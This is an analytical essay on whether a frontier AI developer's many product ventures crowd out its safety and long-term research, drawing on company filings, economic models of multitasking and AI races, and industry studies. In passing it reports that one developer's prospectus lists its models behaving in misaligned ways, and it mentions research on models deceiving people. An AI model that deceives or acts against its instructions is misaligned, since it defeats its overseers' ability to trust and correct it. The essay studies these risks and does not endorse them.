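# Does spreading across many ventures weaken an AI lab's safety work and research?

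## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In its strongest form, the claim is that a frontier developer with many ventures does less safety work and less long-term research than it would with few, and does both less well. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of these companies also run other businesses, from web browsers to advertising.

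The reasoning is that a developer's ventures and safety teams share a limited supply of skilled staff, leaders' attention and compute, the processor time used to train, test and run models. Teams compete most for compute. A team running a venture with customers and a revenue target has a strong case for more, while a team studying how models might deceive people has no sales figures to support its request. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, told staff that the company might miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests", according to Mint's *OpenAI to cut back on side projects*. OpenAI's management used "side quests" to mean projects outside its core business. Simo was worried about losing business customers to Anthropic. Her remark is evidence that ventures can distract a developer, but it doesn't show whether safety work suffers as a result.

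Some critics go further and speak of mission drift, a lasting shift of an organisation's effort away from its stated purpose. A busy year of product launches would not qualify. Measuring drift also requires a stated purpose to compare against, and Anthropic has written one into its legal charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit and to balancing that aim against its stockholders' financial interests.

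### Breadth, shipping pressure and competition

Arguments about AI companies often treat breadth, shipping pressure and competition as one thing, although each can change without the others. Breadth is the number of distinct products and businesses a developer runs at once. Shipping pressure is pressure to release a product or model by a certain date because of rivals, revenue or investors. Competition between developers is the incentive to move faster or relax precautions because a rival might get ahead.

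Safety work at an AI lab can suffer because the lab takes on more ventures, faces a deadline or has a stronger rival. A hypothetical developer called Larch sells one chat assistant and employs 1,000 people, 100 of them on safety. In the first case, Larch buys a video app and a maker of smart speakers. It has promised no release dates and its rivals are no stronger, but the safety team may lose engineers to the speakers. In the second case, Larch still has one product and the same rivals, but it must repay a loan at once unless its next model is on sale by 1 June, so it has to fit ten weeks of planned tests into four. In the third case, Larch has one product and no deadline, but a rival comes close to its best model. Larch's managers then drop a rule that made them hold back any model with unclear test results, because the rival has no such rule. Selling the video app would help only in the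 first case.

AI developers seldom change one thing at a time. Mint reported that while OpenAI was choosing which projects to cut in the spring of 2026, it was also under pressure from Anthropic among business customers and taking steps towards a stock market listing. Its breadth was therefore about to fall just as other pressures were rising. Competition can also constrain a company with few ventures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. This is one reader's interpretation of a legal document, but if he is right, cutting products would not ease that constraint.

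### Safety work and long-term research

Different groups do different parts of an AI lab's safety work. Safety researchers work on alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend) and interpretability (studying the computations inside a model). Evaluation teams test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, often with outside specialists, and the developer publishes the tests and results in a system card, also called a model card. Engineers close to the product teams guard against misuse by building filters that block harmful requests. Other staff monitor for accounts that break the rules, and security staff protect the models from theft.

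Senior managers then decide whether and how to release the model. Most frontier developers guide this decision with a safety framework, a written policy that sets precautions for specific dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A release decision can itself be a safeguard. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that in April 2026 the company at first restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for cybersecurity work because of the model's capabilities.

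Long-term research is work whose results may take years to reach a product, or may never reach one. It overlaps with safety work, but the two are not the same. Testing a model in the week before release to see whether it helps with bioweapons is very short-term safety work, while a search for a new way to train models may take five years and have no bearing on safety. Interpretability research is usually both long-term research and safety work. Department names don't reliably show who does long-term research. Mint found that OpenAI housed the team behind its video app Sora in the research division, so a count of research staff would have included people who were launching a consumer product.

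Spreading across many ventures may well affect some kinds of safety work differently from others. Every new product brings its own risks, so a launch creates demand for tests and filters, but not the same demand for interpretability. A developer that expands could therefore employ more people on safety than before while its safety research shrinks, and a total count of safety staff would not show the decline.

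### What each developer runs

OpenAI has tried the widest range of new ventures among the companies that began as AI developers. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) listed nine side projects in April 2026, including a jobs platform and a technology talk show. OpenAI had already closed the Sora app and paused an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February 2026, was heading for $1 billion a year by August, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI's business remained broad after the cuts. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relayed a description of its "sprawling business model" and reported new tools for customer service and investment banking.

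Anthropic has stayed closer to text and code. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* noted that Anthropic had kept out of audio, image and video generation. Safe Superintelligence has a much narrower focus. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two partners in 2024. They planned to build one product, a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to sell nothing before that.

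| Developer and date of latest entry | Chat; coding | Media generation; advertising | Devices; browsers | Science; robotics | Chips; defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | ChatGPT; Codex | Sora app, closed March 2026; adverts in ChatGPT | Devices in development; Atlas | ChatGPT Health; robotics programme since January 2025 | Own chip with Broadcom, announced 2025; $200 million US contract, 2025 |
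| Anthropic, October 2026 | Claude; Claude Code | None as of March 2026; — | —; Claude for Chrome, an add-on to Google's browser | Claude Science; — | Leases chips; government sales, in dispute with the US over military use |
| Google, with its lab Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemini; Gemini Code Assist | Veo; Search and YouTube | Pixel phones; Chrome | AlphaFold; Gemini Robotics | TPU chips; US contract, 2025 |
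| Meta, 2025 | Meta AI; — | Vibes; Facebook and Instagram | Headsets and smart glasses; — | —; robotics team | MTIA chips; military headsets with Anduril |
| xAI, with its owner SpaceX, October 2026 | Grok; work with the start-up Cursor, April 2026 | Grok Imagine; adverts on X | Starlink terminals; — | —; — | Sells computing power to Anthropic; military launches and satellites |
| Safe Superintelligence, plan of 2024 | None | None | None | None | None |

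A dash means no known business of that kind. The rows for Google, Meta and Safe Superintelligence are older than the others and may lack recent products. On defence, Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* gives the value of OpenAI's contract, and Financial Express describes the dispute that followed Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Selling computing power is also a large business. SpaceX's AI arm could earn $120.5 billion through 2029 from its agreement with Anthropic, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

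Ventures are harder to count than the table makes it look. In July 2026 the menu on Anthropic's website listed ten products with Claude in their names. Nearly all of them are ways of using one family of models, so tests of the model cover part of the risk in each. Anthropic's range also keeps changing. A New York Times article of April 2026, carried in DT Next's *High-wire act*, said the company was releasing new AI products almost every week. Google and SpaceX present the opposite problem, since Google sold advertising long before it sold a chatbot and SpaceX's rockets take no processor time from Grok. The claim depends on how many ventures draw on the same compute, staff and managers as safety work. OpenAI's talk show hardly draws on them, but Sora did, and Rumage notes that it used computing power OpenAI needed for its newest model.

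### What one could measure

Nobody can run OpenAI twice, once with a video app and once without. Any test has to use a substitute, such as the same company at an earlier date, a rival with fewer products or firms in another industry. It also needs an outcome to compare, and there are several to choose from:

- Share of effort: the fraction of a developer's staff, compute or spending that goes to safety work.
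- Absolute effort: the number of people, processor hours or dollars.
- Depth of testing: how long the tests lasted, which dangers they covered, whether outsiders took part and whether they examined the version that went on sale.
- Incidents: cases of misuse, theft of a model, or a model acting against its instructions.
- Commitments kept: what the developer did, set against its safety framework and its other public promises.

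All of these measures have weaknesses. System cards are the main record of testing, and developers write their own. Incident counts rise with the number of users and with how closely a company looks for incidents. Anthropic estimates that customers who were violating its terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That figure could reflect weak safeguards or good monitoring. Commitments are hard to test when their wording is vague. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. An outsider would struggle to show that he had broken this promise. A pledge to give safety a fixed fraction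 of compute would be far easier to check. Safety grades from outside bodies combine several of these measures, so they have the same faults.

The share of a company's effort that goes to safety and the absolute amount can move in opposite directions. The share falls whenever total effort grows faster than safety effort. If Larch's new ventures take it from 1,000 employees to 4,000 and its safety staff grows from 100 to 240, the share drops from 10% to 6% even though the safety staff more than doubles. If Larch then closes the ventures and shrinks to 1,500 employees, with 180 on safety, the share doubles to 12% but 60 safety jobs are gone. At either point, a critic and a defender of Larch could both cite true figures to support their view.

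The same thing can easily happen at a real developer. According to Mint's account of the prospectus, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. A safety team whose compute budget had tripled over that year would still have ended up with a smaller share of the total. Some of that spending goes to answering customers' requests, so it might be fairer to compare safety with research compute alone, which could give quite a different result.

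Whether the absolute amount of safety work or its share of the company's resources matters more depends on the kind of work. A method for detecting deception in a model takes about as much work to invent whether the company sells one product or ten, so the absolute amount matters more. Filters and monitoring have to keep pace with users and products, so a team of fixed size falls behind as the company expands. The strong form of the claim is that breadth reduces the absolute amount of safety work. Evidence of a falling share supports only a weaker version, because the amount might still grow if a profitable venture pays for safety staff the company could not otherwise afford.

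### Confounders

A confounder is a third factor that changes along with breadth and could explain a change in safety work. Company growth is the most obvious one. Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, according to Financial Express, and its revenue went from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Mint reports. A company growing that fast adds products and safety staff at the same time, even if neither affects the other. Growth also distorts the measures. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so safety spending could hold steady per employee and still fall sharply as a fraction of revenue. Headcounts are becoming less reliable too. Claude models wrote 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and if they also do some of the safety work, a count of people will understate it.

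A developer needs to do more safety work as its models get stronger, even if it never adds a product. Stronger models can do more harm, so they need more tests, and testing that was thorough for one model may be inadequate for its successor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research may let its models' capabilities grow faster than its ability to build and check matching safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). If safety work fell behind at such a company, an observer might blame its new products when the cause was the pace of research.

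SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic both went public in 2026, the same year as OpenAI's cuts. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to go public, which is true only if SpaceX, Google and Meta are excluded. OpenAI hopes to list in 2027. A listing can add to the pressure to ship products, because shareholders watch every quarter's sales. It can also bring in money for safety work and force a company to disclose its risks. Anthropic's prospectus has 88 risk factors, and the first is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways. A listing could therefore help or hurt safety work, and the effect may differ between companies.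 Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, which gives them some protection from impatient investors.

The two companies also differ in financial strain. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, according to PYMNTS. The revenues are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI counts only its own share of some. Founding purpose is a confounder too. People who start a company out of concern about AI may choose few products and also do a lot of safety work, without either choice causing the other.

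A cleaner test would track where a developer's processors and engineers go after it closes a venture. If they move to safety tests or long-term research, and no new law or incident forced the move, the venture was probably crowding that work out. If they move to the next coding model, the more likely obstacle to that work is competition or pressure to release products, which having fewer ventures would not have removed.

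## What economic theory predicts

Economists have modelled how employees divide effort between tasks, how companies divide money between divisions and how rivals behave in a race. They built most of these models with schools, factories and conglomerates in mind. Applied to a frontier AI developer, the models give reasons to expect that running many ventures would harm safety work and reasons to expect that it would help. Much depends on what the ventures share with the safety teams and on how the developer uses the money they earn.

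### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee with several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort is a burden that grows faster the more the employee works. The employer sees imperfect signals of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on those signals. The employee adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the added burden.

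If work on one task makes work on another harder, for instance because both take time from the same day, a bigger bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. She also has a reason to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own performance rating.

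An employer can't solve this with a second bonus for the unmeasured task, because there is no measured result to base it on. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract has no bonus in the extreme case where the unmeasured task is essential and the employee minds only how much they work in total, not how the work is divided. Any bonus for the measured task would then lead the employee to put all their effort into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as instructed, so a fixed wage works better. They also cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. This fits the model, although selling components is very different from testing AI.

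Much safety work is hard to measure, like the teaching of curiosity, whereas a product team can report its users and revenue every week. Good safety work prevents disasters, but a careless developer may also avoid them by luck. Suppose a safety team halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster rises only from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the team did its job. Alignment research may also take years to prove useful, and much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on people outside the company, so it would not appear in any manager's accounts.

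Some safety work is easier to measure than alignment research. Managers can count the harmful requests a filter blocks, or time how long engineers take to close a security hole. The multitask model therefore predicts that strong rewards for product results will draw more effort away from alignment research than from filters. It also predicts that a safety team under orders to show results will favour work that is easy to count, such as running tests.

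### An illustration with more ventures

The model can show how breadth might reduce safety work even if nobody values safety less. The numbers here are invented. The staff of Larch, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, divide their effort between safety and *n* ventures. Every task carries a reward of 1, which stands for pay, promotion and personal conviction together. The cost of effort is

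½ × (the sum of the squared efforts) + *k* × (the sum of the products of each pair of efforts).

The number *k* measures how much the tasks interfere with each other, from 0 to just below 1. At 0, they share no staff or attention. As *k* approaches 1, an hour on one task makes the next hour almost as tiring on a different task as on the same one.

Staff add safety effort until its marginal cost, which is the safety effort plus *k* times the total effort on the ventures, equals its reward. Every task has the same reward and the same kind of cost, so each gets the same effort, *s*. Therefore *s* + *kns* = 1, which gives *s* = 1/(1 + *kn*).

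| Ventures | Safety effort, *k* = 0 | Safety effort, *k* = 0.5 | Safety's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.17 | 9% |

When *k* is 0.5, going from one venture to three reduces safety effort by 0.27 units, and going from three to ten lowers it by only another 0.23. When *k* is 0, expanding to ten ventures does not reduce safety effort at all. Safety's share of all effort falls by the same amount in both cases, so a falling share alone does not show that ventures are crowding out safety work.

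A real developer has a different *k* for each venture. For OpenAI, *k* was probably close to zero for its talk show and much higher for its Sora app, which used a lot of compute.

### An illustration with a deadline

Shipping pressure can have the same effect at a company that never adds a venture. Larch now has one product, and its managers raise the reward for work on it from 1 to *a* because its launch is close, while the reward for safety stays at 1. Solving the two conditions together gives a safety effort of (1 − *ka*)/(1 − *k*²). With *k* at 0.5, safety effort is 0.67 when *a* is 1, falls to 0.33 when *a* is 1.5 and reaches zero when *a* is 2. Product effort rises from 0.67 to 2 over the same range.

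An outsider who saw Larch's safety effort fall from 0.67 to 0.33 could not tell from the drop alone whether Larch had bought new businesses or brought its launch forward. The causes can also compound. If Larch has three ventures and the reward for each rises, safety effort reaches zero when that reward is only 1.33.

### Larger staffs and separate jobs

Both illustrations hold the workforce fixed, but a company that adds ventures usually hires. Suppose Larch triples its staff while going from one venture to three, with all rewards at 1 and *k* at 0.5. Each third of the new workforce puts 0.4 units of effort into safety, so the total rises from 0.67 to 1.2, though safety's share of all effort falls from half to a quarter. With the tripled staff, Larch would need seven ventures before safety effort fell back to 0.67.

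Managers can also reassign tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design, the employer does best to give the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one employee and the easiest to another. The employer can then pay strong bonuses for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. At an AI lab, this would mean a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. Separation protects the team's working hours, but the team must still share compute and the chief executive's time with everyone else.

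Another remedy is to remove the competing task. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should restrict an employee's outside business most tightly when the main job is hard to measure, because the employer can't use a bonus to win back the employee's attention. Their finding concerns personal business on company time, not a company's own product lines. If the reasoning carries over, a developer that can't measure safety work well can protect it by giving people fewer other things to do.

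### Exploration and exploitation

Long-term research is at a disadvantage because its results arrive late. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of existing ones. Both draw on the same limited resources. Exploitation produces results sooner and more predictably, so experience encourages an organisation to do more of it. As the organisation gets better at exploitation, exploitation becomes still more attractive. March warned that an organisation can become so competent at a poor activity that it excludes a better one it has hardly tried. In his account, basic research has less certain results and longer time horizons than product development.

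He simulated part of this argument. Fifty people held beliefs about 30 features of the world, and their organisation had its own official beliefs. People gradually adopted the official beliefs, while the official beliefs shifted towards those of members who were right more often. The organisation ended up knowing more when its members conformed slowly, because it could learn only from people who disagreed with it. When each feature of the world had a 2% chance of changing in every period and nobody left, the official beliefs improved at first and then decayed until they were no better than chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members each period prevented this decay.

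The simulation does not model products or budgets. Its results support keeping a research group somewhat separate from the rest of a company, which a developer could do however many products it has.

March's theory also complicates the case for focus, because he counted the search for new markets as exploration. A developer that closes a robotics programme to concentrate on a profitable coding tool has moved towards exploitation, even if its managers call this a return to its mission. Such a cut may harm long-term research if the company comes to expect quick returns from all its remaining projects.

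### How headquarters divides the money

An AI lab's leaders decide which teams get money and processors. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that a headquarters can do this better than a bank because it has the authority to move funds from one project to another. He called this winner-picking. A company can gain from it even if it cannot raise more money overall. Stein's model also implies that winner-picking sometimes works better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects, perhaps because similar projects are easier to compare.

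The effect on safety work depends on what the chief executive counts as valuable. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) attributes to an earlier paper by Stein the argument that a chief executive who wants a big empire will also want a valuable one, so she moves money towards its most valuable uses. Such an executive would pay for safety work that prevents lawsuits or keeps business customers. She would have less reason to pay for work that prevents harm to strangers, unless the law or her own convictions made her count that harm. If she didn't count it, more ventures would mean more projects that she would fund ahead of this work.

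Scharfstein and Stein themselves expected a different failure, in which strong divisions subsidise weak ones. In their model, a division's manager can spend time on productive work or on improving his prospects elsewhere, for example by speaking at industry events. Time away from productive work loses less output in a weak division, so its manager spends more time on his outside prospects. The chief executive must then offer him something to stay. Because she is spending investors' money, she would rather give him a larger investment budget than more cash. The waste is greatest when some divisions are much stronger than others and the chief executive has weak incentives of her own.

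At Larch, the head of a failing video app might bargain to keep processors that would do more good elsewhere, and every extra venture adds another manager who could do the same. The head of safety research could also bargain for compute if rivals want to hire her, since Larch might offer her more to stay. The theory predicts distorted budgets at companies with many unequal divisions, but it doesn't establish that safety research always loses resources.

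### Races between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out well rather than causing a disaster.

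Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting corners gains a team little when the maximum capability, µ, is high, because skill then usually decides the race.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth its safety level *s* times *e*. It also adds danger to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), with an upper limit of 1. If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the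 chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity *e* lowers the risk to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

The race is more dangerous when teams have information about capability than when they know nothing. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs to take only enough risk to stay ahead of the second team, but a close race leaves it little room for caution. With µ and *e* at 1, the risk in this case is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams mean more danger, with one exception. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

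In the model, there is a single race with a single winner, and an unsafe team faces no penalty before the race ends. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that developers might need some safety to make an AI that works in the real world. That would set a minimum level of safety, at least for faults that customers notice.

An experiment with human players gives the basic mechanism some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Players in a stylised game have much less at stake than a company does, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

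Neither the model nor the experiment tests the effect of spreading across many ventures, because *n* is the number of rival developers, not products. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that "fragmentation" shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, but that pool is the whole industry's. A developer that closes nine of its ten ventures faces as many rivals as before, and the race may even become closer if it uses the freed processors for its next model.

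### Why more ventures could help

Research without customers needs spare resources, which economists call slack. A company that must justify every salary this quarter will struggle to keep people on a problem that may take five years, but profits from another venture can pay for that work. Too much slack can also do harm, because managers with plenty of money have less reason to stop weak projects. Nohria and Gulati (1996) found that innovation rose with slack up to a point and then fell. If research at AI labs follows the same pattern, a few profitable ventures would help it and a sprawling collection might not. More innovation would not necessarily improve safety, however, since a lab could just as well use the extra experiments to make models more capable.

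Winner-picking lets headquarters move the extra money to safety work. Larch's headquarters could take $50 million from its video app and spend it on interpretability. A bank that had lent money to an independent video company could not order it to do that. However, Gautier and Heider (2008) point out in *The Benefit and Cost of Winner-Picking* that managers who expect to lose the funds they generate have less reason to generate them, and that managers who receive the funds are tempted to rely on other people's efforts. If a developer takes much of the money its ventures make to pay for research, those ventures may earn less.

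Several sources of income can also reduce the pressure to ship. If all of Larch's revenue depends on one chat assistant, delaying the next version for more tests puts the whole company at risk. If other businesses pay most of the salaries, the same delay is an inconvenience. In the worked example with one product, a reward of 2 for shipping and *k* at 0.5, safety effort is zero. If adding two more ventures reduces the reward for each product to 1, safety effort rises to 0.4, despite the extra demands on staff. In this illustration, diversifying increases safety effort whenever the original reward for shipping was above 1.4.

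Other income protects a company during a delayed launch only if it doesn't depend on that launch. Google could keep selling search advertising while it delayed a Gemini model. Anthropic has less of this protection, because a delay to its next model could hold up improvements to most of its Claude products at once. A venture that loses money is even worse, because the core product has to cover its losses. The protection depends on how much of its income a company would keep if it held a model back, much more than on how many products it has.

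A company with other businesses might also care less about losing the race, which would lower its enmity (*e*) in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With five teams and µ at 1, lowering every team's enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. But a developer whose ventures all depend on having the best model might care more about losing, since a rival's victory would threaten all of them.

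A developer can also learn things from its products that it can't learn in the laboratory, because the public tries many more uses than testers can think of. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it, while a million conversations with customers will almost certainly do so. Offering different products can also reveal different faults. A coding tool with access to a company's files may show dangerous behaviour that would never appear in a chat about recipes.

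This changes the first illustration's assumption that *k* could not fall below zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for tasks that make each other easier, and find that rewarding the measurable task is then more attractive. If work on Larch's ventures made safety work slightly easier, with *k* at −0.1, safety effort would rise from 1.11 with one venture to 1.43 with three. This requires safety staff to have access to records of how people use the products and time to study them. Customers also suffer the effects of any fault they discover. Learning from deployment may be acceptable when the fault is a chatbot's wrong answer, which the developer can correct, but it is a poor way to discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

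Breadth may also help research itself. March showed that when many organisations compete and only first place counts, unusual results matter more than a good average. Several independent projects may then beat a single coordinated effort, even if their average result is lower. A developer with separate teams in robotics, biology and language might find an idea that a narrower one would miss. But the same reasoning gives a weaker competitor good reason to accept worse average results for a better chance of winning, and an AI developer in that position might gamble on safety too.

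### When each prediction holds

Breadth is most likely to reduce safety work when the ventures share processors, engineers and managers, and the company cannot easily get more of them. In the first illustration, with *k* at 0.5, Larch needs two thirds more staff to keep safety effort constant when it goes from one venture to three, and four times as many staff when it goes from one to ten. Money alone may not be enough, because chips can be scarce and a chief executive's time is limited.

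*Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, a study of ordinary companies, suggests that when financially constrained firms want to give one plant more resources, they take capital and workers from others, especially less productive plants outside the core business. It found no evidence of this at firms without financial constraints. An AI safety team resembles the plants that lost resources in one respect, since its output hardly shows up in measures of productivity. The crowding-out argument should therefore apply more strongly to a developer short of cash or chips than to one with plenty of both.

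Breadth is more likely to help when the new ventures make a profit that doesn't depend on the next model, and when someone with authority passes part of that profit to safety. The second condition is harder to meet, because a chief executive who judges teams by revenue has no more reason to fund alignment research after a good year than before it. A fixed safety budget, or a safety team that answers to the board, would make the transfer depend less on her judgement.

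The prediction also depends on the type of safety work. Filter and monitoring teams may grow along with the ventures, while alignment research and other long-term work gain less from an extra product. If competition limits safety work, the number of ventures may matter little for either type.

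## Statistical studies from other industries

Economists have tested parts of these theories on factories, mines, airlines and power stations, which have far longer records than AI developers. Studies of breadth mostly measure its effect on patents or market value, and studies of safety mostly measure how financial pressure affects it, so working out how breadth affects safety requires combining the two.

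### Research at companies bought by conglomerates

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, asked whether a firm's research changes when it joins a conglomerate, a company with businesses in several different industries. Comparing the patents of conglomerates with those of other firms couldn't settle this, because conglomerates choose which firms to buy. The comparison would make conglomerates look better for research than they are if they bought firms with promising research, and worse if they bought firms that had already had their one big idea.

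Seru's solution was to compare firms that joined a buyer in a friendly merger with firms whose mergers fell through. He read news reports on each failed deal and kept only the deals that seemed to collapse for reasons unrelated to research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. If he judged the reasons correctly, which firms merged was largely a matter of luck.

He measured the novelty of a firm's research by how often later patents cited the firm's patents, and compared the change in the two groups, a method economists call difference-in-differences. For instance, if citations per patent fell from 10 to 4 at the merged firms and from 10 to 9 at the others, the merger would account for a fall of five.

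Novelty fell by about 60% at the merged firms relative to the others. Joining a conglomerate caused the drop, since firms that merged without joining one showed no such change. The drop was larger when the buyer already moved money actively between its divisions. Firms that joined conglomerates also produced fewer innovations. Inventors left both groups at similar rates, so departures don't explain the result. The influence of the average inventor's work fell by more than 50% after the merger.

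Seru's explanation is that headquarters can't easily judge a novel project. Researchers who might lose their budget to another division have a reason to exaggerate their projects' prospects, and managers who know this may avoid novel projects. The power to move money between projects, which Stein considered an advantage of large companies, would then discourage the most original research.

Seru's result depends on his reading of why each deal failed. The research may also have moved elsewhere instead of stopping. Conglomerates formed more joint ventures and alliances after these mergers, and about 40% of the effect came from cases where the buyer later formed them. Seru found no difference between the two groups in market value or accounting performance.

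Koh, Wang and You (2020), in *The Bright Side of Diversification*, used the same kind of comparison but also looked at the buyers. Like Seru, they found that acquired firms did worse, by about four patents a year compared with firms whose mergers failed. But buyers gained nearly 18 a year compared with buyers whose deals collapsed. Koh and colleagues think that layoffs and relocations temporarily distract the acquired firm's staff, and that the buyer gains more from the new knowledge than the acquired firm loses. Distraction doesn't easily explain Seru's results, because other mergers also bring layoffs and he found no similar drop after them.

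The study also compared 2,946 annual records from conglomerates with 11,895 from single-business firms, covering 1984 to 2007. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of research spending was associated with 143% more patents at conglomerates and 71% more at single-business firms. Conglomerates spent less on research but got more out of it. They did best when their divisions used similar technology or when a senior executive coordinated research across the company.

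This larger comparison is weaker evidence than the failed mergers, because the firms chose how many businesses to have. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, because a developer that published a method for detecting deception in models and let everyone use it would gain no patents from it.

### How selection can look like harm

Economists have argued for decades about whether diversified companies are worth less than focused ones. The usual method is to estimate what each division would be worth as an independent firm and compare the total with the value of the whole company. Lang and Stulz (1994) and Berger and Ofek (1995) found that conglomerates tended to be worth less than matching collections of single-business firms, by 13% to 15% on Berger and Ofek's figures. Many economists took this "diversification discount" as a sign that headquarters wasted money.

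Campa and Kedia (2002) objected that companies choose to diversify, and that those already worth less are more likely to do so. A firm in a declining industry, for instance, has good reason to enter another. When Campa and Kedia adjusted for this choice, the discount shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga (2004) identified companies' businesses from different data, rather than from the segments the companies reported to investors, and found a premium. In a review, Maksimovic and Phillips (2013) suggest that the earlier focus on bad management may have distracted from simpler explanations, in which conglomerates grow as value-maximising companies would.

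The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers. Suppose two of four developers have stalled and produce four important research results a year, while the other two produce ten. The stalled developers start shopping and games businesses to find new income, and their research continues at the same rate. A survey a year later would show that broad developers produce 60% less research than narrow ones, even though the new businesses had not affected research output.

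Selection can also hide harm, because a successful developer may have the money to buy start-ups and hire safety staff in the same year. Breadth would then appear to have helped in a study that counts safety staff, even if the start-ups took compute that the safety team needed.

Following each developer over time accounts for differences that were there from the start, but not for a decline that was already under way when the developer expanded. Seru's method handles such a decline better because it uses expansions that chance allowed or prevented. However, it needs many companies and many failed deals, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. An average can mislead even with a large sample. *Ideas, Inventors, and Deals*, Bena's review of research on mergers and innovation, attributes the studies' varied results partly to buyers and targets selecting each other.

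### Stock markets and company science

Investor pressure can affect research even at a company that never adds a business. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared firms that went public with firms that filed to do so and then withdrew. Firms often withdraw because share prices fall after they file, so Bernstein used NASDAQ movements in those weeks to separate the effect of going public from the quality of the firm. Among firms that went public, the novelty of in-house research, measured by patent citations, fell by about 40%, while the number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive.

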